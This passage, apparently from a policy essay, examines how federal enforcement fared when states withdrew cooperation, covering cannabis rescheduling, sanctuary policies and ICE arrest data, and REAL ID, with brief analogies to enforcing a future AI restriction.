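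Licensed cannabis cannot lawfully cross state lines either. States forbid their licensees to export it, partly to avoid federal enforcement, and a truck from Oregon to New York would pass through states whose police still make cannabis arrests. Each state with a legal market has therefore had to build its own farms, laboratories and shops. In 2019 Oregon's regulator estimated that the state's growers had enough cannabis to supply its legal market for about six and a half years. That year the legislature approved exports to other willing states, but only once federal law allows them.

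The ban on interstate trade did not stop smuggling. Nebraska and Oklahoma sued Colorado in 2014, complaining that its cannabis was crossing their borders in large amounts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. The taxes and banking rules made legal selling less profitable and kept companies smaller than they would otherwise have been, but they did not close the shops. This result would be useful to a government that wanted to slow an industry, but it falls well short of a ban.

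### The April 2026 rule

President Trump signed an executive order on medical marijuana research on 18 December 2025, and the following April the Justice Department (2026) announced a rule to carry it out. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, signed the full text, the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), which took effect on 28 April. The rule moves medicines containing marijuana that the Food and Drug Administration has approved to Schedule III, where controls are much looser. It also moves marijuana in any form that a state medical licence covers, which matters far more here.

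Everything else stays in Schedule I, including cannabis sold for adult use. The same flower can therefore fall in either schedule, depending on the licence under which it was grown and sold.

A business with a state medical licence may now apply for a DEA registration, which makes its medical sales lawful under federal law. The DEA must accept the state licence as "conclusive evidence" that state law authorises the business. It must register the applicant unless that would be inconsistent with the public interest or with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 United Nations treaty. The registration may not authorise more than the state licence does. If the state suspends or revokes the licence, or the licence expires, the federal registration is automatically suspended.

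Much of the routine supervision also stays with the states. Registered sellers may follow state law on packaging, disposal and physical security. A patient's state certificate replaces a federal prescription if it has the right names, dates and signature. The DEA must accept state records as far as the law permits. Blanche justified this by citing the states' long experience of counting plants, inspecting premises and tracking sales, and wrote that "cooperative federalism best serves the statutory purposes" of the drug laws.

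The treaty also requires a government agency to buy the cannabis crop. Each registered grower therefore sets a nominal price, and the DEA buys the harvest at that price and sells it back for the same amount plus a fee. Until the sale is complete, the grower must keep the crop where DEA officers can inspect it on demand.

Unlike in trucking, the states built their own systems first, in defiance of federal policy, and the federal government then adopted them. State officials don't have to do anything new, so the anti-commandeering rule is not an issue. However, federal officials depend on state regulators whose standards they did not write.

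Sellers have a strong reason to join. Section 280E applies only to Schedules I and II, so medical licensees should escape it, and the rule encourages the Treasury to consider relief for past years. The shop with $1 million in sales would save $63,000 a year. Blanche added that the rule did not determine anyone's tax bill. According to the Associated Press report on ABC News, DEA registration should secure the benefit.

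On 30 October the DEA registered its first dispensaries, more than 900 of them, in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, South Dakota, Texas, Virginia and West Virginia. ABC News reported that nearly 7,000 other businesses had applied. The registered dispensaries sell only medical cannabis, according to *Justice Department Issues Federal Registrations for Hundreds of State-Licensed Medical Cannabis Dispensaries* (2026), by the legalisation campaign group NORML. Many states have merged their medical and recreational industries, which leaves businesses there in an awkward position. *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026) reported refusals in at least six states and Washington, D.C.

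So a business that sells to both groups may have to choose between lower federal taxes and its recreational customers. The DEA can impose that choice on thousands of companies without making an arrest, and applicants have given it their names. It has also told registered businesses and applicants to "establish compliant supply chains" by 29 November (Roberts, *First DEA medical marijuana registrations issued*, 2026). Some in the industry think the terms are too harsh, and an Ohio trade group advised businesses to withdraw their applications because of them (Marijuana Moment, *Cannabis companies should withdraw DEA applications, industry group says*, 2026).

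### Lawsuits and the wider hearing

Both sides have gone to court. On 22 May, Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana, which want the stricter federal law back, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to strike down the rule. They argue in their *Petition for Review* (2026) that the procedure was improper and that the rule exceeds the government's authority under the drug laws and the treaty.

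The procedural argument is serious. Moving a drug to another schedule normally requires a scientific evaluation by the health department and a public comment period. Blanche relied on a provision that lets the attorney general skip these steps when a treaty requires the United States to control the drug. But the same appeals court held in 1977 that health officials must still be consulted in some such cases. Blanche answered that they already had been, in August 2023, when the health department recommended Schedule III. That recommendation covered marijuana in general, so it supports the lower schedule better than it supports distinguishing licensed from unlicensed cannabis. Blanche based that distinction on the treaty, which allows only medical and scientific use.

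A drug-testing industry association and a pharmaceutical company asked the court to block the rescheduling rule while the case continues. The judges refused on 9 September because the challengers had not met "the stringent requirements for a stay" (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). They did not decide whether the rule is lawful. In late November, opponents filed a new brief calling it an "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*). Cannabis companies are also suing over the DEA's restrictions on medical operators. The agency replied that its October guidance "changed nothing" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*).

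A separate hearing concerns all other marijuana. The Biden administration had proposed moving all marijuana to Schedule III, but hearings planned for January 2025 never took place. The Trump administration ordered new ones in April 2026. Administrative law judge Derek Julius held them over the summer, and the DEA limited outside participants to opponents of the change, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers urged Julius in August to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III.

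The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported on gaps in how the government schedules drugs. In October Julius refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the report, but he admitted it and took written arguments on it. The final briefs were in by 6 November, and his decision was still pending, according to *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026).

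Julius can only make a recommendation. If the government moved all marijuana to Schedule III, adult-use sellers would no longer be subject to 280E, one of the most effective federal penalties they face. Their sales would remain federal crimes, because Schedule III drugs can be sold only for medical use and by registered sellers. Most of the present arrangement would therefore survive.

### Public opinion or missing police

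A rival account of these thirty years is that Washington stopped enforcing the ban because most Americans no longer wanted it, and would have stopped even if state police had kept enforcing cannabis laws. Much of the evidence fits. Gallup polls found that about a quarter of Americans favoured legalisation in the mid-1990s, 58 per cent in 2013 and about two-thirds in recent years. Voters themselves decided many of the state withdrawals. Congress could have passed the budget rider without a shortage of police, and Gardner fought for an industry that his constituents had voted to legalise.

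The timing suggests that public opinion is not the whole explanation. Until about 2011 most Americans did not favour legalisation, and successive administrations accordingly threatened doctors, raided growers and won in the Supreme Court. Cannabis shops still multiplied in California. National opinion could not have protected them, but the small number of federal agents available to close them would have.

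Colorado legalised adult use in 2012 with about 55 per cent of the vote. In 2024 about 56 per cent of Florida's voters backed a similar measure, but it failed because the state requires 60 per cent to amend its constitution. The same federal ban applied in both states. Colorado had hundreds of adult-use shops within a few years, while Florida has none because its police and prosecutors still enforce a state ban. The comparison is imperfect because Colorado also created licences, and repealing its ban without them might have produced fewer shops. Still, it shows that public support is not enough to open a market while state officers enforce a ban.

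Public opinion can also affect local policing. In November 2026 Houston's voters approved an initiative to make marijuana possession a low priority for local enforcement, NORML reported, although Texas has not legalised adult use. The two explanations therefore overlap, since opinion largely decided which states withdrew and how much Congress was willing to spend on replacing them, while the federal share determined how much replacing them would cost.

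Enforcing the ban without state police was prohibitively expensive for possession and much less so for shops. The landlord letters suggest that a determined administration could have closed most storefronts with far fewer arrests than the states had made. No administration made a sustained attempt after 2013, so nobody knows whether the shops would have stayed closed or whether the trade would have continued in secret.

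An AI restriction with steady public support would probably remain more effective than the cannabis ban did, since fewer states would stop enforcing it and Congress would be more willing to pay for federal officers. If a state did stop, the cost of replacing its police would still depend on how many people the rule covered and how easily federal officers could find them.

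## Sanctuary policies: withholding custody, information and access

The federal cannabis ban weakened because state police stopped making arrests and there were too few federal agents to make them instead. In immigration, federal officers make most of the arrests, but the main agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has long relied on local jails to find people and hold them until its officers arrive. A sanctuary state or city withdraws some of that help, which deprives ICE of its cheapest way to make an arrest.

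### From booking to handover

Suppose police stop a driver who has no licence and take him to the county jail. Staff there take his fingerprints and send them to the FBI to check for a criminal record. The FBI automatically passes them to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, which compares them with its immigration files. If the files suggest the government could deport him, ICE sends the jail a *detainer*, a request to tell ICE when he is due for release and to hold him for up to 48 hours longer. An officer then collects him, and ICE records an arrest.

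When ICE takes custody of someone from a local jail, the county has already found the person, and the handover takes place inside a secure building. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kang-Brown 2025), published by the Prison Policy Initiative, a think tank that campaigns for less imprisonment, reports from ICE's own records that 45 per cent of ICE arrests between 20 January and 26 June 2025 were transfers from local jails. Many of the people transferred had no conviction, because most people in American jails are awaiting trial.

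Most immigration violations are civil matters, and judges do not sign detainers. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that a county had violated a woman's constitutional rights by keeping her in jail on a detainer alone. Many sheriffs then stopped honouring detainers because they feared similar lawsuits, regardless of their views on immigration policy.

States have found fingerprints much harder to withhold. Illinois, New York and Massachusetts tried to leave the fingerprint-sharing programme in 2011, but the Obama administration said it did not need their consent because the FBI and Homeland Security were exchanging the prints with each other. A state could prevent this only by no longer sending prints to the FBI, and its own police would then lose their criminal record checks. ICE can therefore still learn that someone is in jail in a sanctuary state, but it might not learn when they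 will be released.

### What the rules withhold

Sanctuary rules differ in how much they hold back, and few places hold back everything.

| What the state or city withholds | What ICE loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra custody | Up to 48 hours in which to collect the person | Loudoun County, Virginia |
| Release dates | Knowing when to be at the jail door | Hennepin County, Minnesota |
| Entry to the jail | Interviews and arrests in a secure place | Illinois |
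| Deputised local officers | Local staff who can do ICE's work | New Jersey |
| Driver records | Addresses and other personal details | New York |
| Non-public state property | Places to gather officers and process people | New Jersey |

Illinois has one of the strictest sets of rules. Its police and jails may not transfer anyone into an immigration agent's custody, let agents speak to a prisoner even by telephone, or give them access to non-public databases. They also may not help at the scene of an immigration operation, for example by holding a traffic perimeter. The rules have narrow exceptions, such as when agents have a criminal arrest warrant. Local agencies must report how they answered each federal request, and the state publishes the results, so a sheriff who secretly helps might be discovered.

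Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Texas require local agencies to cooperate with ICE. Much of this cooperation takes place under *287(g) agreements*, named after a section of federal immigration law, in which ICE trains local officers to do some of its work. Every sheriff in Florida has signed one. In some places ICE also pays the salaries of the officers involved.

New Jersey banned these agreements in 2019 but long allowed sheriffs to let ICE into their jails. The Morris County sheriff said in 2017 that he saw no need for a formal agreement because immigration officers were already in his jail every other day.

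### The lawsuits

The Justice Department began suing sanctuary governments in February 2025. *Federal Litigation Between the U.S. Government and Sanctuary Jurisdictions*, a tracker kept by the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, describes similar claims in most of the cases. The department argues that sanctuary rules conflict with the 1996 law on sharing immigration status, frustrate federal immigration law generally, and discriminate against the federal government.

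Judge Lindsay Jenkins rejected all three claims in the Illinois case in July 2025. She held that the 1996 law could not preempt state law because, under *Murphy*, a preemptive law must regulate private actors, and this one gives orders only to governments. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois* summarises her reasoning that immigration law lets states choose whether to help, so a state that declines does not frustrate it. The discrimination claim failed because the federal government could not name anyone whom Illinois treated better. Jenkins wrote that accepting this claim would let the federal government "commandeer states under the guise of intergovernmental immunity", a doctrine that protects federal operations from state control. Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* called the decision the administration's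 first setback in these lawsuits.

Other judges followed her. One dismissed the case against Colorado and Denver in March 2026. Another dismissed the case against Minnesota, Minneapolis, St. Paul and Hennepin County in July, partly because immigration law, as the government read it, would break the anti-commandeering rule.

Boston and four New Jersey cities won on *standing*, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury the court can remedy. Massachusetts law already bars local officers from holding people on detainers, and a statewide New Jersey directive forbids much of what the cities forbid, so striking down the city rules would have gained ICE little. The two decisions did not settle whether the city rules are lawful. But when a state has similar rules, it is hard to win a suit against a city alone, so the government has to challenge the state as well.

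The government's best argument in the New York City case was that it was not asking the city to do anything except stop forbidding its employees to help. That difference matters to a police officer who would like to call ICE. Judge Reyes, who ruled for the city on 15 October 2026, answered that the city would lose control over how its own staff and money were used. He called the argument a "backdoor around the Tenth Amendment", the constitutional provision on which the anti-commandeering rule rests. The law professor Ilya Somin, who defends sanctuary policies, quotes the passage in *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (2026).

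The federal government's one win against a limit on cooperation came in Virginia and lasted twelve weeks. A state law required existing 287(g) agreements to add a dozen conditions by 1 September 2026 or become void. The conditions included requiring ICE to identify its agents in advance and stay away from schools and polling places. On 31 August Judge Robert Payne blocked the law for existing agreements. He thought it probably breached the Contract Clause, which stops states from impairing contracts, and that it regulated federal officers directly (Schmidt 2026, *Federal judge blocks new Virginia limits on existing local ICE agreements*).

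The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, reversed him on 23 November. The agreements already let the local party leave, so the state could require its localities to leave unless ICE accepted the conditions. Judge Toby Heytens wrote that Virginia, having made one choice in the past, "is allowed to make a different choice in the future". All three judges agreed on this point, according to All Virginia News' *Federal appeals court lets Virginia limit local ICE cooperation* (2026). The Loudoun County sheriff, whose jail had transferred 330 people to ICE that year, suspended his agreement within days. His office told a local television station that it would release people on their scheduled date, according to Fox News's *Virginia sheriff's ICE partnership halted by court ruling*.

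ICE may have found a way round that reasoning in New Mexico. The state alleges that, while its legislature was debating a ban on local detention contracts, ICE and Otero County rewrote their contract so that only ICE could end it. If a court upholds the change, the federal government could keep local help despite a state ban by signing similar contracts before the ban passes.

States have fared much worse in court when they tried to control federal officers. The same Fourth Circuit panel voted two to one to keep Virginia's limits on face masks blocked as applied to federal agents. The Ninth Circuit stopped California from making federal officers display identification. The Third Circuit held that New Jersey could not forbid private companies to run immigration detention centres, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Four pending cases are harder because they involve undercover licence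 plates, which Maine, Massachusetts, Oregon and Washington have restricted for some federal agencies. Issuing plates is a state service, which suggests that states may lawfully refuse, but the federal government says the states are discriminating against it.

Appeals on sanctuary rules are pending in several circuits. The most awkward may be in the Second Circuit, which upheld the 1996 information law in 1999, before *Murphy*, and now has a case about New York's refusal to share driver records. By early December 2026 the Supreme Court had not ruled on any of these policies. In September 2025 The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law professors' blog, suggested that the administration had not asked the Court to rule because it expected to lose there too.

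### Jail handovers by state

ICE's arrest records can be used to check whether the refusals had any effect. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein (2025), in *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments*, divided 2025 into two periods, from 20 January to 20 May and from 21 May to 15 October, because the White House demanded 3,000 arrests a day around the dividing date. They sorted arrests by state and place of arrest and adjusted the counts so that each period represented four months. The table gives arrests per 100,000 residents in the later period. Tennessee's split between jails and other places is calculated from their published counts.

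| State | Approach | In jails and lock-ups | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Requires help | 39.1 | 19.1 | 58.2 |
| Tennessee | Requires help | 36.2 | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| New Jersey | Informal jail access | 20.0 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| New York | Limits help | 2.8 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
| Illinois | Limits help | 3.7 | 17.3 | 21.0 |
| Oregon | Limits help | 1.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

Jails account for the whole gap between Florida's and New York's ICE arrest rates; outside jails, New York's rate was slightly higher. If ICE had arrested people in New York's jails at Florida's rate, it would have made about 7,200 more arrests in the state in four months, more than doubling its total. This assumes that the two states' jails held similar numbers of people ICE wanted, which is uncertain. New Jersey's jail arrest rate was seven times New York's, although New Jersey had already barred formal agreements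 with ICE and New York did not ban them until 2026. ICE's access to jails therefore seems to matter more than formal agreements with sheriffs.

Between the periods, arrests outside jails rose by about a quarter in Florida and almost tripled in New York and Illinois. In states where jails were mostly closed to ICE, the agency made most of its additional arrests elsewhere.

Several things besides sanctuary rules could produce these differences. The noncitizen share of the population varies by state, and rates per resident do not adjust for this. New York, Illinois and Oregon issue driving licences regardless of immigration status, so their police have less reason to jail immigrants for driving without one. The federal government chose where to send its large street operations partly to punish sanctuary politicians. The records omit arrests by the Border Patrol, which took part in those operations,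 so they probably understate street arrests in the places it visited. About 15 per cent of the records did not name a state, so Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein inferred it from other details.

Stateline, a news service, removed one of these problems by calculating arrests per noncitizen up to 10 March 2026. States Newsroom's *Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE* reports that Oregon, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Washington, which all have strict rules, had the lowest rates of jail arrests. New Mexico had one of the five highest rates despite some limits on cooperation.

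Street arrests did not follow this pattern. Seven of the ten states with the highest rates had cooperative policies. West Virginia, which has few noncitizens, ranked first because of a single operation. Florida ranked fortieth, about level with Washington. There is strong evidence that sanctuary rules reduce jail handovers, but mixed evidence that they attract street operations.

Comparing the same places before and after a policy change is more convincing than comparing different states. David Hausman, a legal scholar, published such a comparison in 2020, using the dates on which counties adopted sanctuary rules between 2010 and 2015. He found that the rules cut deportations by about a third but did not reduce deportations of people with violent convictions. ICE made few street arrests in those years, so the study cannot show what happens when it makes many. Virginia may provide a newer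 test if other sheriffs follow Loudoun County's.

### Why handovers rose in sanctuary states too

A July 2026 New York Times review, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump blasts ‘sanctuary’ states, but many still aid deportations*, seems at first to contradict this. It examined the 18 states that President Trump had criticised most for their sanctuary policies. In 17 of them, the monthly number of people moving from state or local custody to ICE had risen sharply since the last year of the Biden administration, and in 12 it had more than doubled.

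Both findings can be true because one concerns the growth in arrests and the other their level. New York's jail arrests more than doubled between the two periods of 2025, growing faster than Florida's, but New York's rate was still only a fourteenth of Florida's.

The growth was possible because most sanctuary laws have exceptions for serious crime. California's prisons have transferred nearly 13,000 people convicted of murder, sexual assault and other serious crimes to ICE since 2019. The Biden administration often chose not to collect people from jail if they fell outside its priorities, which the Trump administration dropped. So ICE could take more people from the same states without any change in state law.

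All 18 states also hand over a prisoner when federal agents bring a criminal warrant signed by a judge. Prosecutors in Los Angeles used this to get around the city's and state's rules. They set up a unit that looked for immigrants in local jails, charged them with federal crimes such as re-entering the country after deportation, and arrested them on warrants. Kang-Brown describes a similar gap in detention, where many sanctuary rules stop jails from renting beds to ICE but not to the US Marshals, who hold people awaiting federal trial. A criminal charge therefore restores some of the help that a sanctuary rule removes, but the method is slow because prosecutors have to build a case for each person.

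### Arrests in the street

The federal government's larger response was to send more officers. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had grown from 10,000 to 22,000 officers and agents. Large operations began in Los Angeles in June 2025 and moved on to Washington, D.C., Chicago, Minneapolis and other cities.

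The best measurements come from the Deportation Data Project, which obtained ICE's records of individual arrests and detentions through a lawsuit. *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) used data through 10 March to compare January 2026 with the average for the last six months of the Biden administration. The paper counted only arrests that led to detention, which rose 4.4-fold. Transfers from jails and prisons roughly doubled, while what Blair and Hausman call street arrests rose about elevenfold from a low base.

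"Street" arrests here include those in neighbourhoods and workplaces, but also at immigration courts and the ICE offices where people report for regular check-ins. Most of the rise came from outside the famous operations. Even in its busiest week, Minneapolis accounted for only about 15 per cent of street arrests nationwide.

The mix of people ICE arrested also changed. Arrests of people without any criminal conviction rose 8.7 times, while arrests of people with violent convictions rose 37 per cent. Sanctuary rules explain only part of this shift, because ICE stopped favouring people with convictions everywhere, including in jails that cooperated with it. The rules matter too, since officers searching a neighbourhood meet different people from officers working through a list of prisoners. In Washington, D.C., 81 per cent of the people arrested in the street had only immigration offences.

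No public accounts separate the cost of a street arrest from that of a jail handover, but both can be roughly estimated from staffing in Minneapolis. The government sent about 3,000 officers to the area, including about 2,000 from ICE. Blair and Hausman put ICE's national total at close to 1,000 arrests a day. If six in ten took place outside jails, the city's 15 per cent share of those was about 630 arrests in its busiest week, or roughly one for every three ICE officers. If each officer cost $4,000 a week, each arrest cost about $13,000. At the same rate, a jail handover that took two officers a day would cost $1,600.

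The difference of about $11,000 is probably near the top of the range. Protests occupied many officers in Minneapolis, and some federal agents there were investigating fraud rather than making immigration arrests. Arrests at check-ins cost very little, since the person comes to the officers. Nationally, ICE's arrests rose faster than its staff, partly because it borrowed officers from other agencies and became less selective. The average cost per arrest may therefore have risen less than the Minneapolis figures suggest.

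Congress evidently expected noncooperation to make enforcement more expensive. A law passed in June 2026 gave ICE another $31 billion, partly to support its local partners, and set aside $350 million for operations in places that refuse to partner with it. At an extra $11,000 per arrest, the $350 million would cover the added cost of about 32,000 arrests. ICE made a record 51,000 arrests in July 2026.

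Deportations require more than arrests, and the federal government depended less on states that had refused to cooperate for the steps after arrest. Interior deportations rose fivefold between late 2024 and January 2026. ICE increased the detention beds it used for people arrested inside the country from about 14,000 to 57,000. New funding paid for some of these beds, and others became available because fewer people were crossing the border. The government also stopped releasing most detainees while they fought their cases, and many gave up.

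Street operations hurt the administration politically in a way that jail handovers rarely do. Federal officers killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, during the Minneapolis operation in January 2026, and local businesses lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The administration changed the leadership of the operation and then wound it down. Arrests fell nationally for a few weeks but were rising again by June.

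The refusing states made immigration enforcement more expensive and more visible, and kept many people out of ICE custody, but they could not stop it while the federal government was willing to pay. Few federal agencies will ever get as much money as ICE did. ICE was also looking for people who worked, drove and went to court in public, many of whom had given the government their addresses. Running a forbidden AI model at home requires none of this, so extra officers on the street would be much less useful for finding one.

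## REAL ID: seventeen years of postponed enforcement

When local jails stopped helping with deportations, Congress could pay for more immigration officers, but it had no substitute for the state offices that issue driver's licences, the identity card most Americans carry. In the REAL ID Act of 2005, it tried to make states' own residents demand better licences. Airport screeners first applied the law to individual travellers' cards on 7 May 2025, almost seventeen years after the original deadline of 11 May 2008.

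### A penalty for passengers

All but one of the September 11 hijackers had obtained identity documents, some by fraud, and the commission that investigated the attacks recommended federal standards for such documents. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that called for federal officials to negotiate the standards with the states, according to a U.S. Senate report. Five months later, Congress repealed that process and wrote the standards into the *REAL ID Act of 2005*.

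To meet the REAL ID Act's standards, a state must ask each applicant for proof of identity, date of birth, address, Social Security number and lawful immigration status. It must check the documents with the offices that issued them, keep copies for years and give every other state electronic access to its licence database. No card may be valid for more than eight years.

Under the Act, federal agencies "may not accept, for any official purpose" a licence from a state that falls short of its standards, but the Act does not order states to meet them. Official purposes include boarding commercial flights and entering federal buildings and nuclear power plants. States may also keep issuing cards below the standard, as long as each carries a notice that federal agencies may not accept it.

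REAL ID avoids the anti-commandeering rule because it does not order the states to do anything. Its penalty falls on residents at the airport, whereas a spending condition takes money from the state's budget. Congress was counting on inconvenienced passengers to complain to their state legislators, but they might equally complain about the federal screener who turned them away.

### Maine refuses first

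On 25 January 2007, Maine's House voted 137 to 4 and its Senate 34 to 0 for a resolution refusing to implement the Act, according to JURIST's *Maine legislature refuses to enforce federal Real ID Act* (2007). Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Protests Federal Driver's License Law* (2007) reported that supporters of the resolution said the Act would invite identity theft and cost the state $185 million over five years. The Maine Legislature's *Joint Resolution Memorializing the President of the United States and the Congress* described the Act as imposing an "unfunded national driver's license" and noted that Congress had attached it to a military spending bill.

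That vote had no legal force. In June the state enacted a binding law, the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Prohibit Maine from Participating in the Federal REAL ID* (2007), which also barred the official in charge of licences from changing the application procedures to conform to the federal Act.

The ACLU predicted in *Maine Becomes First State to Reject Flawed Real ID Act* (2007) that many other states would follow Maine. It was largely right, as about half the states passed resolutions or laws against REAL ID over the next few years. Janet Napolitano signed one of the laws in 2008 as governor of Arizona. The following year she became Secretary of Homeland Security, responsible for enforcing the Act.

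### Eight postponements

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to manage two kinds of deadline, one for states to meet the standards and one for travellers to carry cards that met them.

| Decided | Old deadline | New deadline | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 11 May 2008, for states | 11 May 2011 | States' trouble meeting the standards |
| December 2009 | 1 January 2010, interim, for states | None set | 46 of 56 jurisdictions not ready |
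| March 2011 | 11 May 2011, for states | 15 January 2013 | State budgets; a pending bill |
| December 2012 | 15 January 2013, for states | None set | Most states' paperwork incomplete |
| December 2014 | 1 December 2014 and 2017, for cards | 1 October 2020 | Old cards still in use |
| April 2020 | 1 October 2020, for cards | 1 October 2021 | Pandemic |
| May 2021 | 1 October 2021, for cards | 3 May 2023 | Pandemic |
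| March 2023 | 3 May 2023, for cards | 7 May 2025 | Pandemic |

The first change came with the detailed regulations, which the department published just over three months before the original deadline. By the end of 2009, 46 of the 56 states and territories that issue licences had told the department they would miss an interim deadline of 1 January 2010. Officials suspended that deadline to avoid disrupting holiday air travel, according to the Federal Register (2009), the government's daily journal of rules.

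In 2011 the department cited the recession's effect on state budgets and the PASS ID Act, a bill that would have loosened the standards and had led some states to hold back spending on requirements that Congress might soon remove (Federal Register (2011)). The Obama administration had supported that bill, so it had encouraged some of the delay it was now excusing. By December 2012 only thirteen states had shown that they met the standards, and the others received a deferment with no end date, according to *76 Fed. Reg. 12269 (March 7, 2011)*, a summary by NAFSA, an association of international educators.

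The 2014 postponement had a different cause. Residents of states that had recently complied were still carrying licences issued before the change. The Federal Register's *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2014) explains that enforcing the old date would have led large numbers of people in those states to renew early. Because a licence can last eight years, a state's late start could delay the deadline for travellers by almost eight more years.

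The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024), the DHS agency that runs airport checkpoints, lists three pandemic postponements in a proposed rule. Together they account for four years and seven months of the delay, and earlier postponements account for the other twelve years and five months. Attributing all of the later delay to the pandemic slightly overstates its effect. In October 2020, when travellers would have needed the new cards, only 41 per cent of licences and identity cards met the standard. Closed licensing offices explain some of that shortfall, but many states had also started late.

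It is harder to tell which states refused to comply and which were unable to. None of the official notices gives refusal as a reason. The Act lets the secretary extend a state's deadline only for "adequate justification", and a lack of money fits that description better than a legislature's opposition. In October 2016 the department denied Maine an extension because its legislature had voted against parts of the Act, according to the State of Maine's *Homeland Security denies extension of REAL ID compliance period for Maine* (2016). States that said they were trying to comply usually got more time, so reluctant states had a good reason to say they were trying.

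### Why nobody wanted to carry out the threat

The department estimated that more than 90 per cent of the identity documents people showed at airports and federal buildings in 2011 were state-issued. If screeners had refused cards from 46 jurisdictions, much of the airline industry would have stopped. Each state that refused to comply therefore faced less risk of enforcement as more states refused.

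DHS officials wanted to begin refusing licences from noncompliant states at airports in January 2018. In an internal paper from late 2015, which DHS (2022) later released on request, they estimated that this could leave between 40,000 and 350,000 of about 1.9 million daily passengers unable to board. For the high figure, they assumed that all nineteen uncommitted states and territories would make no further progress. For the low figure, they assumed that only four would still lack extensions and that more travellers would bring a passport instead.

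TSA had looked for an alternative to turning away passengers with noncompliant licences. It rejected extra screening for all of them, which would have taken thousands more screeners, and for a random sample, which would have been hard to defend as fair. It also considered using its call centre, which questions travellers who have lost their documents to confirm their identity, but staffing it for so many people would have cost too much. That left TSA to choose between turning passengers away and accepting their cards.

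The governors of Minnesota, New Mexico and Washington told the department that their legislatures saw no need to act without a date for airport enforcement, and many legislators doubted that the date would ever come. They had seen deadlines pass in 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2013 without any passenger missing a flight because of REAL ID, and states that had spent money early had gained nothing over their neighbours.

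The threat to reject noncompliant licenses at airports would be believable only once most states had complied, because until then enforcement would hurt too many passengers. But most states would comply only if they believed the threat. Each postponement was sensible at the time, since enforcement would have caused chaos at airports within weeks or months, but it also gave the remaining states more reason to wait for another.

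DHS partly avoided this problem by starting with smaller penalties. In April 2014 it stopped accepting licences from noncompliant states for entry to restricted areas of its own headquarters, and then extended the rule in stages to other federal buildings. Sixteen agencies reported 24,394 encounters with such licences in 2015. The visitors generally had to show another document or follow a different entry procedure, and the department heard of no agency systematically turning people away. The number of states and territories that complied or had promised to comply rose from 13 in 2012 to 37 in 2015.

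Officials credited their outreach and the states' worry about enforcement. The end of the recession probably helped, as did grants that reached $263 million. In January 2016 officials announced that airport enforcement would begin on 22 January 2018. On that date every state either met the standards or held an extension, so screeners did not have to refuse residents of any state.

### At the checkpoint after May 2025

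In January 2024 about 56 per cent of the licences and identity cards in circulation met the REAL ID standard, and in 22 states and territories fewer than 40 per cent did. In its final rule, TSA (2025) forecast that only 61.2 per cent nationally would meet it by the May 2025 deadline. Officials decided against a ninth postponement, partly because travellers had learned to expect one. After the March 2023 extension, the number of compliant cards had grown by only about half a per cent a month.

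Instead they let agencies phase in enforcement over two years, with full enforcement by 5 May 2027. An agency could begin by accepting an old licence and giving its owner a warning notice. The day before the deadline, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, told Congress that people without a compliant card could still fly, though they might face an extra step. Screeners did let them through, some after additional checks.

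In December 2025 TSA (2025) announced a fee as the penalty. From 1 February 2026, passengers without acceptable identification could pay $45 for an identity check called ConfirmID, valid for ten days of travel. Less than two weeks earlier TSA had proposed $18, but officials found that the checks would cost more than they had thought, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Houston Airports' *No acceptable ID?* (2026) warned travellers that paying does not guarantee a flight, since TSA may fail to verify their identity. The fee was still $45 in mid-November 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026).

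ConfirmID resembles the call centre that TSA had found too expensive in 2015, except that the traveller now pays for it. It also fits the Act, which bars screeners from accepting a substandard licence but not from letting its owner fly after verifying their identity another way.

TSA put the share of travellers with acceptable identification at 94 per cent before the fee began, according to Secret San Francisco, a local news site. TSA (2026) reported 95 to 99 per cent in early data after the change. These figures are well above the share of compliant cards because they include passports and military identification, and because people who never fly have little reason to get a REAL ID. At some 2.5 million travellers a day, the remaining 1 to 5 per cent is 25,000 to 125,000 people. That overlaps with the range that had worried officials in 2015, which helps explain why the government chose to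 charge a fee instead of turning these travellers away.

Demand for the cards has continued. By November 2026, New Jersey had issued 750,000 that year, and the average wait for an appointment had fallen to three days from 73 at the start of the year, according to Newsroom America's *REAL ID Wait Times in New Jersey Fall* (2026).

### The case that the design worked

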